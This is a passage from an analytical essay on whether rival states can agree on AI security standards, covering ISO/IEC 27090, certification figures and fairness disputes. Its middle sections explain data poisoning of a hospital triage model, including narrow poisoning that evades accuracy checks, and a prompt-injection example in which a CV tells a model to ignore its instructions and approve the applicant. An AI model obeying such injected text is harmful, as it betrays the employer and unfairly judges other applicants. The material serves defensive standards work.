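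Let *s* be the value of a state's own protection, *c* the extra value it gets when its rival follows the same text, and *L* the intelligence it loses when its rival is protected. The four payoffs, in the order of the table, are *s* + *c* − *L*, *s*, −*L* and 0. The state wants its rival to adopt only if *s* + *c* − *L* is greater than *s*, which simplifies to *c* > *L*, so the gain from a common text has to exceed the intelligence lost. In the example, *c* is 1 and *L* is 1.5, so the condition fails.

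If *L* were greater than *s* + *c*, here 3 points, both states would still adopt, but both would be worse off than if neither had. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma, with a common interest in weak security because each had a great deal to learn from the other's files. That seems far-fetched for the United States and China as a whole, though perhaps less so for their intelligence agencies.

A government's vote in a committee also depends on what it thinks would happen without the text. If China is going to secure its systems under its own rules anyway, the United States loses the intelligence in either case, and blocking the text would only forfeit *c*. The United States loses *L* by voting yes only if the text itself makes China secure. Voluntary guidance probably makes little difference to security in two countries with large security industries of their own, which is a reason to expect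 both to let it through.

Even a state that doesn't spy may prefer its rival unprotected. Some governments care about how much they gain relative to a rival, as well as how much they gain overall, a concern that scholars call relative gains. Suppose a state subtracts from its own payoff a fraction *k* of what its rival gets. In the plain security case, it values joint adoption at 3 − 3*k* and adopting alone at 2, since the rival then gets nothing, so it wants its rival protected only if *k* is below one third. At *k* = 1, the contest is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and the state still adopts but would much rather do so alone.

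Stein argues that world politics cannot be entirely zero-sum, because with more than two states, not every pair can be in a zero-sum relationship, and some must have reasons to cooperate. Even if the United States and China would rather not deal with each other, each may want a common text to serve customers in the 53 other countries that participate in SC 27. However, a text that has to suit so many members may commit them to less.

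A state sometimes wants its rival to have good security. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both governments saw a clear benefit in avoiding accidental escalation (a large *c*), and the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without giving away sensitive details of their weapons (a small *L*).

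The nearest equivalent in AI would be a powerful model that criminals or terrorists could steal from a poorly defended laboratory in the rival country and use against anyone. A government that feared this more than it valued its own access to the laboratory would have reason to press for strict common rules on protecting models. Rivals have the strongest reason to demand security standards of each other in this case, and that reason depends on the harm third parties could do.

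### What governments do about each other's weaknesses

Intelligence agencies have long kept some software flaws for their own use instead of reporting them to the manufacturer. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, using code that Microsoft said had been stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had apparently wanted to use the flaw against others enough to leave American users exposed too. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

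A state that keeps secret a flaw in a product both sides use therefore preserves its access abroad but lowers *s* at home. The same would often be true of attacks on AI, because developers in the United States and China train their models by similar methods, and a way to poison one model may work on another.

A dispute over copying models shows a more one-sided interest. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of industrial-scale "distillation", which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, over millions of requests.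 They used proxy services ("transfer stations") to get round regional restrictions, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say this made the companies' models much quicker and cheaper to develop.

This is only the American account. If it is right, Chinese companies have a great deal to lose from better protection of American models, while American companies have less to lose from better protection of Chinese models, many of which anyone can already download. The table gives both states the same payoffs, so it leaves out this difference. Given the unequal stakes, China would probably accept a general text on AI security but resist a clause that obliged providers to prevent distillation.

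It could do so without defending theft. The agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful technique, and object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the companies' terms. These campaigns don't require breaking into a computer, because the model answers each request. Anyone drafting a standard would have to decide when ordinary use of a model becomes an attack on it, and the two countries have opposing interests on that question.

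The agencies told American companies to monitor for suspicious accounts, to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and to share intelligence with one another. They also called for information-sharing with allied nations, but they did not propose common rules as a remedy. Altered answers work only while the people collecting them can't tell which are false, so a company would be foolish to describe its method in a document that Chinese experts were helping to write. For this reason, some good defences can't go into an international standard.

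The disclosure of new cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 is harder to interpret. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) announced that American AI companies had told them of discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. Their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

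People in China had to work out the rest from the American agencies' wording. Hu (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, noticed that the agencies used the plurals "companies" and "discoveries". Hu inferred that more than one company had made a discovery, and that the unpublished work probably threatened current encryption more than the papers Anthropic had published on 30 November. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had each found weaknesses unrelated to the papers.

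One explanation for the secrecy is caution, because publishing an attack before users can replace the vulnerable system puts them at risk. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explained attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher, but neither attack affected systems in use. The other explanation is national advantage, since the US government now knows more than its rivals about weaknesses in systems that they may also use. The American agencies presented their response in terms of American leadership and defence against adversaries. Nothing in the public statements shows that the government is exploiting the weaknesses. But a government that wanted to exploit them would also keep the methods secret, so the secrecy alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

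The public warning is better evidence of a shared interest. Segal (2026) suggests in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that many operators had put off replacing their encryption because the threat seemed abstract and the work is expensive and disruptive. The US government could not have alerted thousands of American organisations without alerting everyone else, and any Chinese organisation that takes the advice will become harder to spy on. The American agencies evidently judged that protecting their own side was worth this loss, as expected from the payoffs with spying. They did not need China's agreement or a common text to issue the warning.

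AI may also reduce what a government can gain by keeping such secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside America are also doing research, and Chinese models are already good enough to find critical flaws in proposed encryption standards. If a rival is likely to discover a weakness within months, a government loses less by helping the rival fix it. *L* would shrink, and governments might have more reason to want strong common rules. The prospect of rivals finding the same weaknesses could also make governments hurry to use the ones they have found.

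### What rivals can share without much risk

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research rivals could do together without harming themselves. They think joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or help a rival in particular. It might also expose sensitive information about a country's other technology, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They rate these risks for four areas of work.

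| Area | Advances AI capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

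Protocols, which include standards, are best suited to cooperation between rivals because their drafters write down existing knowledge. If every party already knows the material, no one gains an advantage from its publication. The drafters also don't need access to each other's AI systems, and they can leave out any subject that would require sharing secrets. The remaining risk is that a government or company will use the process to promote its own interests, as in the disputes Krasner described. Bucknall and colleagues regard such abuse by Chinese participants as the exception.

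Verification means checking an existing claim. An inspector might confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data without trying to discover everything the developer used. Governments can agree in advance on what the inspector may learn, as they did under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of limited resolution. The risks are somewhat higher than for protocols because an inspector in a data centre may notice how its owners protect it, and a partner could build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

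Evaluations and infrastructure carry more risk. A method for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities can also help a developer improve them, and a partner can misuse its access to shared computers.

These ratings are researchers' judgements and cover only risk. Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to compare the benefits of each area, so a low risk rating does not mean that governments will want to work on that area. Even so, the ratings count against the claim that security is the easier subject for rivals. The paper is about AI safety, and it rates standards as relatively low-risk because they contain common knowledge, which a safety standard can do as much as a security standard.

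Working together on security can be riskier for rival states than working together on other subjects. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail, and few governments would show it to a rival. Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks raises a similar problem. Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with testing whether a model produces false or biased content, which need not reveal any secrets.

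They do see room for common standards on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief would want to copy. International standards for cryptographic equipment are a precedent, since countries agreed on the framework while keeping their own implementations secure. But a developer's particular measures must stay confidential, and the partners should share only high-level protocols that do not reveal weaknesses in existing defences. Rivals can safely write such a standard together because it leaves out much of what a defender would most like to know.

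Verification matters more for restraint than for security. A state doesn't need proof that its rival is doing the same when it protects its own systems, but it does when it slows down its own developers. If governments could reliably check how much computing power a rival was using to train a model, they could agree on restraint without relying on trust, and so meet Stein's requirement for collaboration. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues wrote that methods for doing this were still at an early stage, and thought they would have to withstand physical tampering.

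## How much do existing security institutions and specialists speed up the work?

SC 27's decades of experience greatly reduced how much new text AI security standards needed, because drafters could refer developers to existing rules and add only what is specific to AI. It is much harder to show that this saved time, since ISO/IEC 27090 still took about four years and SC 27's other recent projects have moved at a similar pace. Where the work did go quickly, someone had already written the AI-specific part.

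### What SC 27 had before it took up AI

In the early 1980s an ISO committee set up a working party to write ISO's first security standards. Its members came from Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, and ZfCh, the German government's cipher office, held the German seat. The working party grew into a subcommittee with groups on secret-key and public-key encryption. SC 27 replaced the subcommittee in 1990.

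China was not one of the five founders, but by August 2026 Chinese experts led SC 27's advisory groups on strategy and operations. The support team of the working group that wrote ISO/IEC 27090 also had both American and Chinese members by then. Some people stay for a long time, such as Edward Humphreys, a British member of the original working party who still runs the group responsible for ISO/IEC 27001.

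SC 27 now has more than 2,000 registered experts. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) lists more than 4,500 across all of JTC 1's committees, so if the two counts are comparable, over two fifths of JTC 1's information technology standards experts work on security. In 2019 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 reported more than 180 publications. By August 2026 it had 257, with another 69 standards in development.

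When SC 27 started on AI, its members already had a common vocabulary. ISO/IEC 27000 defines the terms that the rest of the family uses, such as risk, likelihood and consequence, so an American and a Chinese expert drafting a clause on "risk treatment" don't first have to agree on what the term means. But a shared vocabulary can also slow drafters down. Until the 2026 edition, according to the certification company DQS, the committee could update a shared term only by fully revising the parent standard. Individual standards may now define and update their own terms, which should help with a subject that changes as fast as AI. The change came too late to help much with ISO/IEC 27090, which SC 27 finished the same year.

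The committee also had a management system standard and a catalogue of security controls. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company decides what information it needs to protect, assesses the risks, chooses controls, checks whether they work and corrects what doesn't. ISO/IEC 27002 describes 93 controls to choose from, such as restricting access and keeping logs. Independent auditors visit the company and issue a certificate if it meets the requirements of 27001, and accreditation bodies check the auditors. SC 27's scope includes accreditation and auditing requirements, and ISO lists the International Accreditation Forum among the organisations that can read the committee's documents.

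### Who holds the certificates

China has more ISO/IEC 27001 certificates than any other country. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's yearly count, gives 33,359 for China and 4,260 for the United States, out of 96,709 worldwide.

China's share of certificates is somewhere between a third and a half, depending on the source. *The impact of ISO/IEC 27001 certification on digital trade*, an ISO-funded study by three Chinese students (Wu, Liu and Niu), gives China 39,835 of the world's 83,016 certificates in 2023, or 48 per cent. For that year, the study uses the Chinese regulator's figure for China instead of the survey's because the two were so far apart. The survey's world total for 2023 was only 47,291. The study counts 43,181 certificates outside China, so the survey's figure for China must have been only about 4,100. The survey's totals therefore suggest that certificates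 doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the increase was probably closer to 16 per cent.

These certificates help explain why Chinese companies might want an international text. Wu and colleagues studied two Chinese technology companies, H3C and DPtech, and found that certification helped them enter markets at home and abroad. Buyers in government, finance and telecommunications often require a certificate or give extra marks for one. In the payoffs between rivals, this advantage is part of *c*, the extra value of following the same rule as everyone else. American companies hold about an eighth as many certificates, so they probably have less invested in this rule.

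But several other subjects have such systems too. The same survey covers their management standards, including some that are plainly about safety.

| Standard | Subject | Certificates worldwide, 2024 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security | 96,709 | 33,359 (34%) | 4,260 |
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,474,118 | 651,851 (44%) | 28,783 |
| ISO 45001 | Health and safety at work | 542,527 | 355,480 (66%) | 2,427 |
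| ISO 22000 | Food safety | 59,521 | 25,888 (43%) | 120 |
| ISO 13485 | Medical devices | 31,215 | 4,595 (15%) | 3,573 |

Organisations hold more than five times as many certificates for health and safety at work as for information security, and two thirds of the health and safety certificates are Chinese. Auditing medical device makers is also closer to auditing the hospital's triage model than most information security auditing is. If a large certification industry made standards easier to agree on, safety standards would benefit at least as much as security standards.

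Auditors can certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard from the AI committee, SC 42, but not against ISO/IEC 27090, the security committee's AI project, because it only gives guidance. The existing auditors have therefore been more useful to the AI committee than to the security committee's project.

### Data poisoning, from the old controls to the new

In the hospital example, the attacker adds false records about sepsis to the training data. A developer who followed ISO/IEC 27001 and chose sensible controls from the catalogue would already have three defences against this, even if they had never heard of data poisoning.

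1. Access control: only a few named people can add or change training records, and they lose that access when they change jobs. An outsider has to steal one of their accounts first.
2. Integrity checks: when a batch of records arrives, the developer computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and computes it again just before training. If anyone has altered a single urgency score in between, the two fingerprints won't match.
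3. Supplier rules: the records come from other hospitals, so the developer's contracts oblige those hospitals to protect their own systems and report any break-in.

Existing general standards can address some threats to AI. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) give the example of poisoning. Quality assurance standards already dealt with "data manipulation", which includes poisoning, but someone reading about a measure against manipulation wouldn't learn that it also worked against poisoning. For this part of the problem, the standards committees mainly had to write guidance making the connection.

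The old controls fail if the records were false from the start. Suppose the attacker is a clerk at one of the supplying hospitals who is authorized to enter records. Access control doesn't block the clerk, the hospital has kept to its contract as far as it knows, and the matching fingerprints show only that the false records arrived intact.

The developer now has to examine the contents of the records. Bezombes and colleagues point out that machine learning uses so much data that people may not be able to check its quality by hand. The developer can instead compare records across hospitals to see whether one rates sepsis as unusually mild. It can also train the model with and without a suspect hospital's records and compare the results. Finally, it can keep a set of trusted cases that no supplier has touched and test every new version of the model on them.

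Even a good test can miss a narrow attack. Suppose the trusted set has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis, and the clean model catches 90 of them. If the poisoned model catches only 40, its overall accuracy falls by just half a percentage point, which the developer might put down to chance. Recall, the share of sepsis cases caught, falls from 90 per cent to 40, which is hard to overlook. But an attacker might poison only the records of sepsis patients who take a certain drug. If five of the 100 take it, and the clean model caught all five but the poisoned model misses them, recall falls only from 90 per cent to 85. Bezombes and colleagues likewise say that metrics in general are better at revealing massive attacks than specific ones.

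It gets even harder if the model keeps learning from new patients after the hospital installs it. The developer would have to check the data as it came in, which Bezombes and colleagues considered possible in principle but still a matter for research.

ISO/IEC 27090 follows roughly the same order, from the old controls to the new. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, its first main clause deals with applying ordinary information security, and the next two describe how an attacker can compromise an AI system and how to defend against such attacks. It covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, with about a page on each. The official scope, which the Serbian standards institute reproduces in ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), limits the document to threats "specific to" AI systems. SC 27 could set that limit because it had dealt with other threats elsewhere.

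The drafters also borrowed from outside SC 27. For the stages of an AI system's life, they used ISO/IEC 22989, which sets out AI concepts and terms, and ISO/IEC 5338, on life cycle processes. For detection and defence, they used ISO/IEC 42001 and another governance standard. Most of this material came from SC 42, the younger AI committee, which had to finish it before the security guidance could use it. SC 27's own documents would not have been enough.

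### What ENISA expected in 2023, and what has changed

Bezombes and colleagues started from the idea that AI is essentially software, so what applies to software can apply to AI if somebody explains how. They concluded that ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27002 and the quality standard ISO 9001 could partly reduce the risks to an AI system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The study said existing standards help only partly. A company earns an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for how it runs its organisation, which doesn't show that any particular model is secure. The hospital's developer could hold a certificate and still have no good test for poisoned records. The study also found that existing standards did little in practice to help trace data and AI components over their lifetimes. They also lacked metrics and test procedures suited to machine learning. In some areas researchers hadn't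 yet worked out what a good defence was, so there was nothing to standardise.

In March 2023, ISO/IEC 27090 was still at the preparatory stage, and ETSI's group on AI security had published only reports. Since then ISO and IEC have published the guidance the study called for, and ETSI has published a European Standard with requirements. As described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the EU's draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act goes further. It covers the poisoning of training data and of ready-made components that developers build on, as well as inputs designed to make a model err. It is also meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is good enough. If these remain in the final text, they would fill part of the gap in test procedures.

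The study's first recommendation was that everyone use the same AI terminology for cybersecurity. That has gone less well, largely because of how many specialists there are.

### Agencies, catalogues and a shared trade

Government security agencies have been part of this work since the German cipher office joined the first working party. Britain's NCSC and America's CISA, which wrote the 2023 guidelines behind ETSI's standard, already had staff whose job was to explain attacks to companies and who could apply to AI what they had learned from other software. The NCSC now refers developers to the standard and has arranged its advice to them under the headings of ETSI's technical specification.

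Agencies like these give allied governments a head start, but their expertise may not reassure a rival. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which also spies abroad. A Chinese expert could accept that the NCSC's advice was technically sound and still wonder what the agency had left out.

Drafters can also draw on catalogues of known attacks, so a working group does not have to discover and name each one itself. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, which lists techniques used against AI systems and gives real cases. The US standards institute NIST has a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks on learning systems and defences against them. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. The OWASP AI Exchange, an open-source project, links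 threats to controls. If someone proposes a clause on evasion, the others can look up what evasion is and how people have done it.

Sometimes the same people write the catalogues and the standards. Rob van der Veer founded the OWASP AI Exchange and also co-edits the EU's AI security standard, according to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). This reuses expertise directly, but the draft standard, prEN 18282, still needed a rewrite and ran late.

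The catalogues have also multiplied. In April 2026 OWASP, NIST, the SANS Institute and four other organisations formed a group called MOSAIC because conflicting guidance was slowing down computer defenders. SANS describes a practitioner who opens documents from ten respected bodies and finds ten different definitions of AI risk. One of the group's first tasks was to agree on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean, three years after ENISA had called for common terms in a study. The OWASP AI Exchange contributed a shared taxonomy that links terms and controls across the members' documents. All seven founders already worked on AI security and none represented a rival state, so experts can evidently disagree about terms even without geopolitical rivalry.

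In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas gave a reason to expect specialists to agree across borders. He described "epistemic communities", networks of experts whose knowledge governments need. Their members share certain values and beliefs about what causes what, accept the same tests of whether a claim is true, and want policy to move in the same direction. When governments face a technical problem they don't understand, they turn to these experts, who may give similar advice in different capitals.

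Security specialists fit much of this description. They believe that systems should withstand attack and that unnecessary access makes attacks easier. Most importantly, they can settle whether an attack works by trying it. If an American researcher shows that 200 false records make a triage model ignore sepsis, a Chinese researcher can add the same records to the same model and check the result, so neither has to trust the other's government. The Finnish and Chinese universities that compiled security findings on China's proposed encryption methods relied on this same way of testing claims.

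This is probably the best argument for an expertise advantage, but it has two weaknesses. First, Haas's theory isn't specific to security. His best-known case was the Mediterranean in the 1970s, where marine scientists helped persuade governments, some of them hostile to each other, to act together against pollution. Pollution is closer to a safety problem in the sense used for AI, because no attacker was trying to pollute the sea. Second, safety researchers can also repeat each other's experiments. Anyone with the triage model and enough elderly patients' records can check whether it misses sepsis when there is no fever.

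The second weakness is that experts' shared profession doesn't show that they persuade their governments. SC 27 has officers from both the United States and China, which shows only that both countries take part. Experts who agree that an attack works may still disagree about which defence everyone should adopt, particularly if their employers sell different ones.

### A familiar cure that does not carry over

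Experience can also mislead. SQL injection is an old attack on websites that exploits SQL, the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a hospital's website asks for a patient's name, pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command and sends the command to the database. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name may be able to read or change every record. The remedy, called a parameterised query, is to send the command first, with a blank for the name, and to send the name separately. The database then treats whatever arrives in the blank as a name, even if it looks like a command.

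Prompt injection looks like the same problem as SQL injection. If a company uses a language model to score job applicants' CVs, an applicant can hide a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them, and the model may do so. The NCSC at first suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", two years before Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) recounted the suggestion.

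By December 2025 the NCSC's view had changed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of the agency's technical directors, calls the comparison dangerous. David C had noticed that many colleagues with web security experience misunderstood prompt injection because it reminded them of SQL injection. A programmer can keep commands and data apart in a database because the database handles them differently, but a language model receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to prioritise their instructions, but they are adding a distinction that the model doesn't have built in. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

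Prompt injection seems to need more than extra guidance on existing software security measures. In ENISA's study, most of the remaining work was to explain how existing measures applied to AI or to wait for research to mature. But the best defence against SQL injection doesn't work against prompt injection, because it relies on a separation between instructions and data that language models lack. A working group that began by adapting the clause on SQL injection would have to discard it.

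Other familiar measures do help. David C recommends assuming that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and limiting what the model can then do. If it reads emails from strangers, for instance, it shouldn't have access to tools that a stranger couldn't use. Security specialists have limited privileges in this way for decades. The system should also log what the model does, so that operators notice the failed attempts an attacker is likely to make first. Filters that block known phrases are much less useful, because there are endless ways to reword an attack.

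No developer could honestly claim to meet a clause saying that it "shall prevent prompt injection," but an auditor could check a clause saying that a model reading outside text shall have no access to payment tools. Drafters with security experience will probably think of the second clause quickly, provided they have given up on requiring complete prevention.

### What reuse did to the timetable

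Working through SC 27 does not seem to make drafting much faster, since two of its recent AI projects each needed around three years to get through the enquiry stage. ISO/IEC 27090 took roughly 31 to 42 months. Its companion standard on the privacy of AI systems began in 2023, according to ISO27001security, and the national bodies' vote on the draft was due to close by the end of February 2026, a span of 26 to 38 months. The second project may have gained a little from the first, but the ranges overlap.

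ISO/IEC TS 27103 is a useful comparison because it has no AI-specific content. It explains how to use existing ISO and IEC standards within a cybersecurity framework, so it consists almost entirely of reuse. iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity — Guidance on using ISO and IEC standards in a cybersecurity framework* (2026) lists the main change from the previous version as an update to match the 2022 edition of the control catalogue. The new version came out in February 2026, more than three years after that edition. The work may have started late or had low priority, so the gap doesn't measure drafting time, but it does suggest that SC 27 can be slow even when updating its own documents.

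The management-system template can't explain a lead for security either, because it doesn't belong to SC 27. ISO makes all its management standards follow a common outline, from understanding the organisation through planning and operation to correcting faults. ISO/IEC 27001, ISO 9001, the workplace safety standard and ISO/IEC 42001 all use it. SC 42's drafters also copied ISO/IEC 27001's practice of listing controls in an annex and having the company explain which ones it applies. They benefited from SC 27's experience without being members, and published ISO/IEC 42001 well before the security guidance came out.

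ISO/IEC 27090 might have taken even longer if SC 27 had started from nothing, though nobody can test this. But existing institutions save time mainly on writing, and most of the time spent developing a standard goes into collecting and answering comments. An old and successful committee has more people to satisfy. SC 27 has about three times as many participating countries as it had in 1990, and any of its 2,000 experts may know something about the subject that the draft leaves out. The time spent answering so many qualified readers may offset some of the time the committee saves by having good material.

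Established committees probably help more with spreading a finished standard than with completing it. Bezombes and colleagues explain that CEN and CENELEC have a separate cybersecurity committee whose main job is to turn international standards, especially SC 27's, into European ones. The new vocabulary standard is taking that path, with iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 27000* as the European draft. If European bodies adopt ISO/IEC 27090, they already have a committee that can do the work.

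ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, remains the best example of reuse speeding up a standard, but its history began before the agencies' 2023 guidelines. ETSI's group on AI security had been working since 2019, and by March 2023 it had published five reports, including one on the security of the data supply chain and another on possible defences. At that stage, the group was working out what later standards might need to require. Those years should not all count as drafting time, because the text of EN 304 223 comes mainly from the British code of practice. But by the time ETSI's members saw a draft with requirements, their own specialists had been explaining the threats to them for several years.

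## Is security really less a matter of values than safety?

Rules for protecting a model from attack seem to raise fewer disputes about values, as long as they are narrow. They let each country decide what the model should do, so governments can accept them while disagreeing about fairness, speech and acceptable risk. But officials in Beijing and London also use the word "security" for much broader matters, some of them very political. And a safety rule can avoid disputes in the same way if its drafters make it narrow enough.

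### A rule that leaves the purpose blank

Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each run a chatbot. The American one answers questions about the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and the Chinese one refuses. Both companies want to be sure that the model they are running is the one they approved, unaltered. A clause in a standard could require developers to take a fingerprint of the approved model and compare it with the running model every day. Both companies could follow that clause, and the committee writing it would not have to decide which chatbot was better.

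Many security clauses work this way because they take the owner's purpose as given. In the hospital example, the fingerprint check confirms that the triage model in use is the approved one. A safety clause must address whether the model was good enough to approve. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis. On a cautious setting, the model finds 49 but wrongly marks 300 other patients as urgent. On a less cautious setting, it finds 45 and wrongly marks 80. The hospital has to choose between catching four more cases of sepsis and avoiding 220 false alarms, each of which takes a nurse away from another patient. Better measurement would make these numbers more reliable, but it wouldn't settle which setting to prefer. A country with few nurses may reasonably choose differently from one with many.

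Even a single country can find this hard. In November 2026, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a list of ten gaps in the control of AI in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The first is "Define the harms and acceptable risks". *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the House of Commons, also reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

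Security involves value choices too. A developer who screens training data for poisoned records will also throw out some honest ones, and these may come mostly from small rural hospitals whose patients look unusual in the data. The model would then learn less about those patients. Deciding how much of this loss to accept for better protection is a question of fairness. A security committee can often leave that decision to the developer, whereas such decisions are the subject of a fairness standard.

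### Shared rules without shared reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements of this kind incompletely theorized. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein 1995) describes how people in a legal dispute agree on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When an abstract principle divides them, they move to something more particular. Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people with different ultimate standards could often still agree on secondary ends. Sunstein extends the idea from courts to other parts of social life, including democratic debate.

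Experts from different countries could support a clause that limits who can copy a model's weights, each for a different reason. An American expert may want to protect trade secrets, a Chinese expert may want to keep foreign intelligence agencies out, and a German expert may worry that the weights reveal personal data. None of them has to accept the others' reasons or even hear them. ISO and IEC rules encourage this by requiring objections to be technical.

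The weakness appears in cases the drafters hadn't considered. Suppose the clause forbids "unauthorised" changes to a model, and a government secretly orders a developer to alter one. The experts never discussed who may authorise a change. To decide whether the order breaks the rule, they would need to know the rule's purpose, which they left out.

In a second kind of incompletely theorized agreement, people agree on an abstract formula but disagree about what it requires in practice. People who write a constitution, for example, may all support freedom of speech or equality under the law but interpret them differently. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes these agreements from agreements on particular practices. The clause on copying weights is an agreement on a particular practice. A joint statement that "AI must be secure" would be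 an abstract formula, and two governments could sign it with quite different plans.

### What fifty standards experts said about fairness

Much of the evidence that values get in the way of standards comes from a 2025 study by Roberts and Ziosi for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in large language models as their case. They sought as wide a range of views as possible, including people who wrote standards for the established bodies, people who worked for competing organisations such as business consortia, and people who used standards in government or industry. They wanted the outside views because people who write standards have an interest in their own institution writing more of them.

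The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help make language models fairer, but saw four obstacles. Few companies had a strong incentive to adopt the standards. Civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries took too little part in writing them, and the technology was changing faster than the committees could work. Finally, many doubted that standards bodies were equipped to handle questions of value at all.

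One interviewee said that standards grew out of technical work, where a committee could specify a device and how to measure its safety. Fairness depends much more on circumstances, which the committees have no tradition of discussing. In the interviewee's experience, they tend to define a proper procedure without addressing the ethical question.

Another interviewee gave an example from employment law. Under the American four-fifths rule, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. If a model shortlists 50 of every 100 men and 38 of every 100 women, the ratio is 76 per cent, which is a warning sign. With 40 women it would be 80 per cent, and the process would pass. The interviewee said a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain under its equality laws.

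That is a serious obstacle to a common fairness standard, but it arises between two close allies. It is evidence that values make safety standards hard to agree on, and evidence against the idea that the difficulty is particular to rivals. If Britain and the United States can't use the same test for a fair shortlist, including China may not be what makes agreement hard.

Some interviewees were more optimistic and thought a standard could offer more general technical guidance without taking an ethical position. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 report on bias, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness. A committee taking this approach could agree that the triage model is less accurate for elderly patients if it catches 90 per cent of sepsis cases among the young and only 60 per cent among the old. The committee could explain how to measure the gap without saying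 whether a hospital may use the model. Its members would be doing the same thing as Sunstein's lawyers, but on a safety subject.

The study can't show that security is easier, because Roberts and Ziosi did not ask about security. They also say their case is not meant to represent every area of AI, and fairness is probably among the most contested. Part of the difficulty is technical. An auditor can calculate the selection rate of a model that sorts job applicants, but a model that writes text may disadvantage people in many ways, and researchers have not settled how to measure them all.

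The interviews also suggest that values can slow a committee down by attracting newcomers. Fairness matters to many people who have never worked on standards, and some interviewees said that newcomers who couldn't attend regularly had reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed. A committee on encrypting model weights would probably attract fewer newcomers, so it might finish sooner even if its members disagreed just as much.

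Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should write fairly general rules on well-established problems and leave fast-changing test methods to quicker organisations. By that advice, a subject's suitability for a standard depends on how settled it is. Ordinary access control would be more suitable than fairness in language models, but a mature safety procedure would also be more suitable than a defence against prompt injection, which security specialists still don't know how to prevent.

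### One Chinese word, two English ones

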